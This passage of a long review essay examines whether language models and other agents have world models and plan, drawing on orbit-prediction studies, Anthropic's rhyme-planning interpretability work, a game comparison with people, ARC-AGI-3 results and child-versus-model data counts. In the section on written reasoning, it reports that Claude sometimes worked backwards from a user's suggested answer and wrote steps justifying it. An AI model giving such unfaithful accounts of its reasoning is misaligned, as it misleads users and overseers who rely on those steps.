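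Vafa's team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, capturing more than 99.99% of their variation (R² above 0.9999). The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19m₁, which doesn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

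The researchers also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the other 440 values. The masses in each solar system were fixed, so applying the inverse-square law required working out only one constant. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models, so the difficulty was recognizing when to use it. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

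Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the result with the specially trained transformer depended on how the researchers had set it up. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and used a separate token for each. At the start of training, such a network has no idea that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it never fully learned how they fit together. Liu's team made three changes:

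- They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors before they built up.
- They varied how many past positions the network could see.

When the network was given the last 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). When the network was given only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for force. Two successive positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, and predicting its path with Newton's law requires no other information from the past. The network given 100 positions also had a world model, but it matched Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

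This reply has limits. Liu's team chose a window of two positions because they already knew Newton's answer. All their planets orbited a star of the same mass, which made the force easier to work out than in the original study. They also read the force with a probe and did not repeat Vafa's test of how the network learns a new task. In their experiments, the Keplerian network made better predictions than the Newtonian one because it was less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy can therefore favour the shallower model, which should worry anyone who hopes that prediction alone leads to deep understanding.

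### Planning a rhyme

A network can have a world model and never use it to choose an action. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit".

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. A model that didn't plan ahead could instead write most of the line before choosing a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green", although this no longer rhymed. In both cases,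 the words leading up to the ending changed too.

So Claude had chosen where the line would end and then written towards it. This is good evidence of planning because the intervention changed both the goal and the steps taken to reach it. But Claude planned only one line ahead, and it controlled the outcome, which was a word it would write itself. It didn't have to predict how anything else would respond, which Sutton says language models can't do.

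### What a capable agent must contain

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

The proof involves offering the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a light 30% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it choose whether success means the light coming on at most k times or more than k times. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. Its choice switches at around k = 30, so the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.3.

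If the true probability is P, the error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of perfect. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For the lever, with n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.065. If δ is 0.2, the limit rises only to 0.072. With goals of 10,001 steps and a perfect agent, the limit falls to 0.0065. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore reflect their environment more accurately. The team also showed that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome.

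The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the current state completely and get from any state to any other. The agent must also do reasonably well at every goal of the relevant kind. Real language models don't meet these conditions. An agent working on a website or in a company's files sees only a small part of the situation, and it may do very well at one goal and fail completely at another that looks similar. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such agents, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) treats world models as proven necessary for general-purpose agents.

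In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if an outsider can recover the model from the agent's choices. Even a large enough table of memorised responses would meet that definition. The theorem gives good reason to expect very capable agents to have information about their environment, but it doesn't show that they plan.

### Planning in writing

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models is usually model-free, because no part of the algorithm predicts where a step will lead. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why such training would teach a model to think, when thoughts earn no reward and don't change the outside world.

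They describe the agent's situation in two parts: the state of the environment, s, and the agent's thought state, τ. In a reasoning model, τ is the text that the model has written but that won't count as part of its answer. An ordinary action can change s and earn a reward. A thought changes only τ, and delays any reward by one step. The learner will come to prefer a thought, which changes τ to τ′, only if

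γV(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best ordinary action has a value of 0.5. A thought that raises the value of the situation to 0.6 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent should think before acting. If the thought would raise the value only to 0.55, it is worth 0.495, and the agent should act now.

Thinking therefore does the same job as planning, because it improves the agent's next action in its current situation, but it doesn't have to involve looking ahead. Hanna and Corrado showed this with a transformer that moved around a 5 × 5 grid. In pre-training, it learned to head for the bottom right corner after the symbol A and the top left corner after the symbol B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to output A, move to the first corner, output B, and move to the second. A version that could not output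 the symbols learned much more slowly, and versions without pre-training didn't learn at all. Outputting a symbol triggered a skill that the network already had. Similarly, a language model can learn to think by reinforcement learning because pre-training has already given it useful ways to continue unfinished reasoning.

In one mathematical model, a perfect agent would never think, because it would already know the best action and thinking would only delay the reward. Real transformers may never reach that point, because they can compute only a limited amount in a single pass and may always need to write out steps for some problems.

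Hanna and Corrado's experiment with language models is less informative than their theory. They asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers, with or without written working. The working raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 5% to 96% and every other model's too. But the researchers wrote the working themselves and included the correct partial sums, which left each model with one addition to do. The experiment shows that correct intermediate steps help, but not that the models would have produced them.

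A chain of thought can also include look-ahead. A model working on a proof might propose induction, work out what the next step would require, find that it fails, and try something else. It has then proposed an action, predicted the result and rejected the action, all in text. Model-free training will strengthen this habit if it leads to correct answers. "Model-free" describes how the developers trained the system, and a system trained this way can still learn to plan. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a much smaller network, trained by model-free reinforcement learning to solve box-pushing puzzles. The network's internal computations proposed sequences of future moves and evaluated them.

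The steps a model writes may not always be the ones it used to reach its answer, though. Lindsey's team found that when a user suggested an answer to a hard maths problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it. To find out whether a model planned, researchers should therefore change the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models rely mainly on recognizing patterns and plan poorly in unfamiliar situations. His evidence on planning comes from a 2025 study by Duchnowski and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of points. The models' accuracy dropped quickly as the problems got bigger, and a simple method that always took the best-looking next step did as well as most versions of the models.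 The best system overall was a version of GPT-4o that translated each problem into code and passed it to a program built to solve such problems. Both models are non-reasoning models from 2024. The study didn't test people, so it can't show that people plan better.

### When the real environment is cheap

In coding and mathematics, a model often doesn't need to predict the result of an action, because it can take the action and observe the result. A coding agent can run the tests. A model writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, can submit a step and see whether it is valid. These checks take only seconds, and a learned simulator would be less reliable.

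Sutton made a similar distinction when he spoke to Patel. He said that mathematics is "more like standard planning", because the consequences of each step can be computed, whereas people and animals have to learn how the physical world behaves. Success in mathematics therefore shows that a model can search and reason well, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict the results of actions in the world. Even in mathematics, the model has to choose which steps to try, because there are too many to check them all. That choice depends more on a good sense of each step's value than on a simulator.

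Simulators should be more useful where real attempts are slow, expensive or risky. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI research, where testing a proposal can mean training a model. A language model reads the records of earlier experiments and predicts how well new proposals will work. The researchers then run only a few of the proposals it rates highest and add the results to the records.

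### Having a model, simulating with it and learning from it

An agent can have a world model without simulating, and can simulate without learning anything lasting from it. In the A-to-B example, the model-based agent's stored facts are its world model, and it simulates when it uses them to imagine trips. It would also learn from the simulation if it used the imagined trips to update stored values, so that it could look up the answer next time.

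The Othello network has a partial world model, but its task was only to output legal moves, and the experiments don't show that it simulates how a game might continue. A reasoning model that tries out steps in a proof is simulating, but it learns nothing lasting from this while its weights stay fixed.

Developers have begun to train language models specifically as simulators. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called a language world model. An agent chooses an action, and a language model predicts what the agent will see next, based on the history so far and a description of the environment. The prediction becomes part of the history.

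This is hard because an agent's observations show only part of what has changed. Deleting a file may print nothing, but a later command that needs the file will fail, so the simulator has to keep track of the deletion. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state of a realistic environment may also be too large to fit in a prompt, and a simulator that receives a fixed selection of files may be missing the one that determines the result. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to writing from left to right, which commits a model to the beginning of an observation before it has produced the rest. It proposes models that start with a garbled version of the whole observation and gradually correct it, which makes it easier to keep the parts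 consistent.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* presents a language model trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including websites, Android phones and computer terminals. The model reasons in writing before it predicts each result. Developers can use it to create unusual problems on demand, which makes it useful even where the real environment is easy to run and would be more accurate. The team reports that agents trained on such problems did better than agents trained only in real environments.

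These agents do learn from simulated experience, which may also reduce the amount of real data they need. But their developers build the simulator, decide what it should simulate, and train the agent on the results. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, argued that agents should make their own simulators. An agent could then correct its simulator whenever a prediction was wrong, without waiting for a person to notice.

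Sutton went further in the same interview and said that the field had no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it. That is too strong, since Google DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and used it to plan, and LeCun lists several systems that have done the same for robots. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as thinking of a journey as "take a flight" rather than a long series of muscle movements. Language models get many abstractions of this kind from human writing, but it is much less clear whether they can form new ones from their own experience and keep them.

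## How do people, language models and model-based agents compare on the same games?

An unfamiliar game tests whether a learner can form new ideas from its own experience, because the learner has to discover the rules before it can plan with them. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built agents on the same games. It used recordings from the Tomov team's study of rules in the brain, in which 32 people each learned six games in a scanner.

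### The games and the players

The games take place on small grids of coloured squares, and nobody tells the player what the colours mean or how to win. In Bait, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door without stepping into a hole, and can fill a hole by pushing a box into it. In Chase, the player catches birds that flee. A caught bird becomes a carcass, and any other bird that touches the carcass turns into a predator that hunts the player, so the order of the catches matters. Each game has nine levels, and later ones add new rules. People had 60 seconds on each level.

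The researchers ran three purpose-built agents on the same games:

- Double DQN is model-free. It's a successor of the Q-learning programs that played Atari games.
- EfficientZero V2 is model-based. It learns a neural network that predicts the next situation and reward, and searches through possible futures before it moves.
- EMPA, the Explore–Model–Plan Agent, is the rule-learning program from Tomov's study. Its designers gave it the full vocabulary of rules that such games can have.

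The other players were eight reasoning models, five from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. At each step, a model received a text listing the colour and position of every object and replied with a move. Its prompt also contained all its earlier observations, moves and reasoning, along with a general explanation of how grid games work and some hints about finding rules. Its weights never changed, so it learned only in context.

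To give the model-free agent a fair chance, Botos's team fixed seven bugs in the version from the 2023 study, including one that had restricted its random exploration to two of its six actions. They also tried 256 configurations for each set of levels.

### Steps to a first win

To compare learning speeds, the team counted the steps each player took on a level up to and including its first win. They then measured the distance between a model's step counts and people's, using logarithms so that the distance depended on ratios rather than differences.

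If people need 40, 80 and 160 steps on three levels and an agent needs 80, 80 and 320, pairing the sorted lists gives ratios of 2, 1 and 2. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, and the distance is their average, 0.46. For lists of different lengths, the calculation finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the team used natural logarithms, a distance of 0.28 means that the counts typically differed by a factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3 means a factor of about 20.

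| Player | Distance from people | Levels solved | Median steps for a later win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Eight language models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | – | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28. Seven of the eight language models came closer than EMPA did, and both deep-learning agents were far from people.

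The distance includes only levels a player won, which is a serious weakness. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest language model, solved 12 of 108 levels (11%), yet it counts as more human-like than EMPA, which solved 64%. The model furthest from people, DeepSeek V4-Flash, solved 59%, more than all but one of the others. The distance also compares whole distributions, so a model could score close to 0 even if it were quick where people are slow and vice versa.

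The solve rates have problems too. A model had to win a level twice in a row before it could go on, so one hard level could keep it from reaching any later ones. People went on to the next level after a minute whether they had won or not, and their 75% seems to include levels they reached that way. But people played under time pressure, while the models had unlimited time between moves. Each language model also played each game only once or twice.

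EfficientZero's results depend heavily on which experience is counted. It first trained on three easier warm-up levels for each game, and the distance of 3.22 includes that practice. In an appendix table that apparently leaves the practice out, EfficientZero's typical first win comes at 173 steps, compared with 73 for people, and it solves 80% of levels. (The table calculates solve rates differently from the main results. EMPA's rate is 54% in the table and 64% in the main text, while DeepSeek V3.2's is 87% and 65%.) So the model-based agent could handle new levels reasonably well, but only after a great deal of practice that people didn't need.

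### After the first win

A player who has understood a level should need fewer steps to win it again, because they only have to carry out a solution they already know. People took a median of 32 steps for each win after the first. EMPA and EfficientZero were nearly as quick, while the language models took 45 to 88 steps.

One cause, visible in the models' written reasoning, is that on a second attempt a model often replayed the exact path that had won the first time, detours included, even when it had already described a shorter route. In some cases it went to the door, then to the key, then back to the door, although it had already learned that it needed the key first. The smaller models also failed to adjust to the new positions of characters that moved at random.

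This repetition faded in the larger Qwen models and almost disappeared in the DeepSeek ones. But even the quickest language model took about 40% more steps than people did, so repetition can't fully explain the gap. The agents with built-in planners had an advantage here. Once an agent has the right rules, its planner will normally find the shortest route, whereas a language model may not search for one.

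### Predicting brain activity

The team also tested whether the models represent the games as people do. They showed seven of the language models the same sequence of situations that each of 21 participants had seen, and recorded the models' hidden states before they produced any output. They then fitted a regression that predicted activity in each part of the person's brain from these hidden states, and tested it on levels it had not been fitted to. Separate terms in the regression accounted for brain activity that could be predicted from button presses, the time, or which game and level the person was playing.

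The best language models predicted brain activity most accurately in visual areas, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. EfficientZero, the best of the other agents there, stayed below 0.015. The language models' lead was roughly tenfold in the other regions too.

A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Brain scans are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories have found correlations of similar size. To estimate how much of the signal any model could predict, researchers usually give many people the same stimulus, but in a game each player's moves create a different one. On the first level of Bait, half the participants had made a unique sequence of moves within about four steps. Nobody knows how close the models came to the best possible prediction.

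The tenfold lead is also over a weak baseline, since a language model with random weights did about as well as the game-playing agents. Training improved the predictions by a factor of six to seven, so the language models had learned something relevant. EMPA was at a particular disadvantage because the researchers could compare only a compressed version of the rules it had inferred, without its planning.

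The language models seem to have shared with the brain a description of the current scene. Telling a model the rules of the game or cutting its record of past events to a tenth made little difference to its predictions of brain activity. Both changes should have affected a representation of what the player had learned. The researchers had also prevented the models from reasoning or choosing moves during this test, and they conclude that the match reflects how the models represent the state of the game, not how they learn or plan. The model that best predicted brain activity, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was not among the three that solved the most levels.

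### Built-in planning and prior knowledge

With all their practice counted, EfficientZero, which is model-based, and Double DQN, which is not, were about equally far from people in how they learned. The language models, which have no built-in planner or separate world model, came much closer. An explicit model-based design was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for learning these games at a human pace, and the results count against the idea that such a design is what makes people quick learners.

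EMPA plans with an explicit model, as EfficientZero does, but it starts out knowing what sorts of objects and rules to expect, so its results don't isolate the effect of architecture either. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tested it on 90 games of this kind. It learned more efficiently than people on about two-thirds of them and less efficiently on the rest, nearly always within a factor of ten. They estimated its advantage over deep reinforcement learning at up to a thousandfold.

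The quick learners all had prior knowledge. EMPA's designers built knowledge into it, people bring a lifetime of experience with objects and games, and language models are trained on many descriptions of both. Zelda and Lemmings, two of the games in the study, are loosely based on famous video games, though the models received only colours and coordinates. The experiment can't completely separate the effects of knowledge and architecture, because it didn't include an agent that combined a language model's knowledge with a built-in planner, or a language model trained without any text about games.

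The result also doesn't show that planning is unimportant, because the language models planned in writing. In one run of Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 began with about 12,000 characters of reasoning, mostly about which object it controlled. It moved up, saw the dark blue square move up, and concluded that it controlled that square. It then worked out that the green square was 8 steps away and the orange one 15, and decided to go to the green one first. When it later touched a gold square and died, it considered whether gold might be an enemy.

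The better players seem to have needed this writing. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 55% to 19%. But reasoning only helps a model that can reason well enough to find the rules. Without reasoning, every model solved at least 13% of levels, which is more than the smallest Qwen model solved with it, so the researchers' description of a uniform collapse isn't quite right.

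### Language models on the two-step task

The two-step task, in which a win after a rare transition distinguishes planners from model-free learners, allows a more controlled comparison than a video game. But few researchers have given it to language models, and the tests are old. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) that GPT-3 appeared to use a model-based approach, whereas people tend to mix the two. *CogBench* (2024) later included the task in a set of psychology experiments for scoring language models. (The version that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama had no rare transitions.)

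These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the task appears in a great many published papers, so a language model could have learned the expected pattern of choices from them. Second, a learner's choices on the task can't show what kind of algorithm trained it. In an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the task by model-free reinforcement learning, using an actor and a critic. By the standard analysis, the network still behaved like a planner.

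### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known comparison of people and AI systems on unfamiliar games is a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and has to find out how the game works and what counts as winning. The foundation tested every candidate game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them could finish. It keeps most of the chosen games private.

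The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people need h actions to complete a level and an AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15. A system that completes all five levels in twice as many actions as people scores 25% for the game, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

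The human standard is higher than the average tester's performance because, for each level, h is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% (*How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, July 2026).

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026) show that models made little progress until the summer. In September, ARC Prize reported a near-perfect score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results that the foundation released on December 4.

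| Results from | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

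The last two columns differ in what a model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. The developer's features also preserve its hidden reasoning and condense the history when it gets too long. With these features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% in the standard set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such features if they are available to all customers and were not developed for this test. People also remember their earlier thoughts, so the last column is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

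The low scores in March were therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than they seemed. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it custom software for managing its history, though it stayed at 0% on another. The foundation inferred that the model could perceive the grid well enough but lacked a good strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores depend on perception, not planning. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because the software also let the model process past grids with code, which could have helped it recognise objects. Perception might also help explain why Botos's open models did so well in May, when the strongest commercial models were still scoring under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, since Botos's team gave its models a ready-made list of objects.

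By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that it did this by building explicit models of the games. It took notes in its own shorthand on where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is model-based planning, and a clear exception to LeCun's remark that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

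Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, took the result as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and a commercial system was now making them. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. This limits what Astra can add to the argument about architecture, because nobody outside OpenAI can be sure what it contains or how the company trained it, whereas Botos's team tested models with published designs.

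The benchmark can't show how robust the ability is, which was Marcus's main question. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A model of such a game can be exactly right, which is rarely true of models of real-world things such as a customer or a kitchen.

The action counts also start only when the new game does, so they leave out everything a model learned in training, which may include practice on similar games. The foundation believes models had such practice, deliberately or not, for the two earlier versions of its benchmark. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to be unlike the public ones, which makes such practice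 less useful but doesn't rule it out. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did, but this comparison leaves out the experience that both had before the game began.

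## How much more data do language models need than people?

Most of what a language model knows before it starts a new game comes from text, so people usually measure the data gap by comparing the number of words in the model's training data with the number a child has heard or read. The ratio is enormous, but it depends heavily on what one counts, and some widely repeated figures are out of date.

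### Counting words

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, starts from transcripts of 42 children, who typically heard about 1,537 words an hour from adults. With 12 waking hours a day, that makes 561,000 words a month, or about 81 million by the age of 12 if the rate never changed. The rate varies between families by a factor of 1.71 per standard deviation, so children within one standard deviation of the typical rate would have heard roughly 47 to 138 million words by that age.

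Other estimates are similar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 24 to 84 million words by age 12, including speech that the child only overhears. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) adopts an older figure of 30,000 words a day, which gives 131 million by the same age. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) allows for 100 million to a billion by age 13. A billion seems impossible from speech alone, because the child would have to hear nearly 300 words a minute for 12 hours a day, about twice the speed of normal conversation. A keen reader could add tens of millions of words. About 100 million is therefore a reasonable estimate for a 12-year-old, though it could be off by a factor of three or four.

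Some developers of open models disclose how much text they use. A LessWrong essay on data efficiency, which Byrnes disputed in the comments, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. English text has about three words for every four tokens, so Qwen 3's corpus is equivalent to roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what the child has encountered. Hearing it all at 30,000 words a day would take about 2.5 million years.

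The same essay puts the gap at "roughly four orders of magnitude", or 10,000-fold, although the corpora in its appendix imply more than 100,000-fold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives three or four orders of magnitude, which was about right when the paper first appeared in 2023, but training corpora have grown since. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10–100 million words for children with 1–10 trillion for models, a gap of between 10,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

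### Counting everything else a child takes in

Children also see, touch and move. By one published estimate, the senses gather about a billion bits a second. A person has been awake for about 400 million seconds by age 19, which at that rate comes to 4 × 10¹⁷ bits. Qwen 3's training text, stored at 16 bits per token, comes to 5.8 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the person has received about 700 times more data than the model.

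But almost all of those bits are redundant. Someone who looks at a wall for a minute learns very little from the last 59 seconds. In 2024, LeCun made a calculation that looks more careful. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, and concluded that the child has seen 57 times as much data as there is in 10 trillion tokens of text.

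The LessWrong essay corrects this estimate. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 *bits* a second, and both eyes see much the same scene. Together, the eyes would send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. If each token of text carries about 4 bits of information, Qwen 3's corpus holds 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child has still received more data, but only about 17 times as much, and much of it is repetition.

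Byrnes objected that people born blind, and even deafblind people, become just as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He roughly estimated, using figures he had not double-checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. A deafblind 12-year-old would then have taken in at most 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, about a twelfth of the information in Qwen 3's corpus. He added that anyone who counts what sighted people see should also count the images that models train on.

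This is a good reason not to assume that the volume of sensory data makes up for the missing words. Experience outside language may still matter, since a blind child handles objects, moves around and talks to people who answer. The evidence from deafblind people is less clear, because many could see or hear in infancy, and those who learn a language are often taught intensively.

A more basic problem with all these ratios is that the child and the model don't end up knowing the same things. A leading model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Byzantine history, in dozens of languages. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply". Dividing one amount of data by the other compares how much data each learner had, which may be very different from how much each would need to learn the same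 thing.

The gap between how much data language models and people need depends on whether they are acquiring a first language, learning a new skill on top of years of other learning, or picking up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

### Learning language from a child's worth of text

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train good models on very little text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the current limits as 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one.

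The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) found that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Guessing would score 50%, individual people score close to 90%, and people's pooled answers score 96%.

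A model trained on a child's worth of text gets most of the way to adult performance on this test, and much of the learning happens in the first 10 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these small models match a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, so the test barely measures whatever the larger model gained from its extra data.

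Progress since then has been slow. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in May as 80.75%, below GPT-BERT's score from 2024, and the best Dutch and Chinese entries were at about the same level. (Changes to architecture and training objective have helped most, and Mayer Martins and colleagues found that a million words of interactive feedback improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.)

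The models also have an advantage. Most train on the same text several times, often ten, so a model with a budget of 100 million words may process a billion. The organizers once defended this by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories. That is plausible, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organizers gave no evidence for it.

Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes earlier. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduced a test of such constructions, along with training text that is mostly transcribed speech. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words of this text scored 65%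 overall and barely beat guessing at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't fix this, though children have adult-like syntax by about five, after hearing roughly that many.

Knowledge of the world is weaker still. In the EWoK test, a model chooses which of two continuations makes sense in a given context, so guessing scores 50%. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best model in the 100-million-word track scored 59.5%. In the smaller track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 49.1% for its own model and 50.6% for the official GPT-2 baseline. Charpentier and colleagues also describe research in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, especially by saying too much or too little.

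Feng's team used training data closer to what real children hear. They trained small models on transcripts of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. When trained on all 2.8 million tokens, the models scored up to 67% on a grammar test that uses a child's vocabulary. They scored 50% on world knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

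However, by Frank's count, a child hears 2.8 million tokens in only about five months, and the models got the words without the video. The result shows how little models can learn from a small sample of transcripts, but not quite how they compare with toddlers. The words that were easier for the models to predict did tend to be the ones that children learn earlier.

Frank found that the gap in word learning grows as children get older. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

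t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ measures how fast learning accelerates. If children heard words at a steady rate and every hearing counted equally, κ would be 1. In data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, it was between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11.5, the odds of saying a word more than triple between 18 and 20 months, although the child's total experience of language grows by only 11%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

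Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversations with children. The models' κ was about 1, and each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove, however much the model had already read. The comparison isn't perfect, since children's brains mature while they listen, and parents reported which words their children said. But it means that no single ratio can describe the gap even for vocabulary, because two-year-olds and four-year-olds learn at different rates.

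### Learning a new skill

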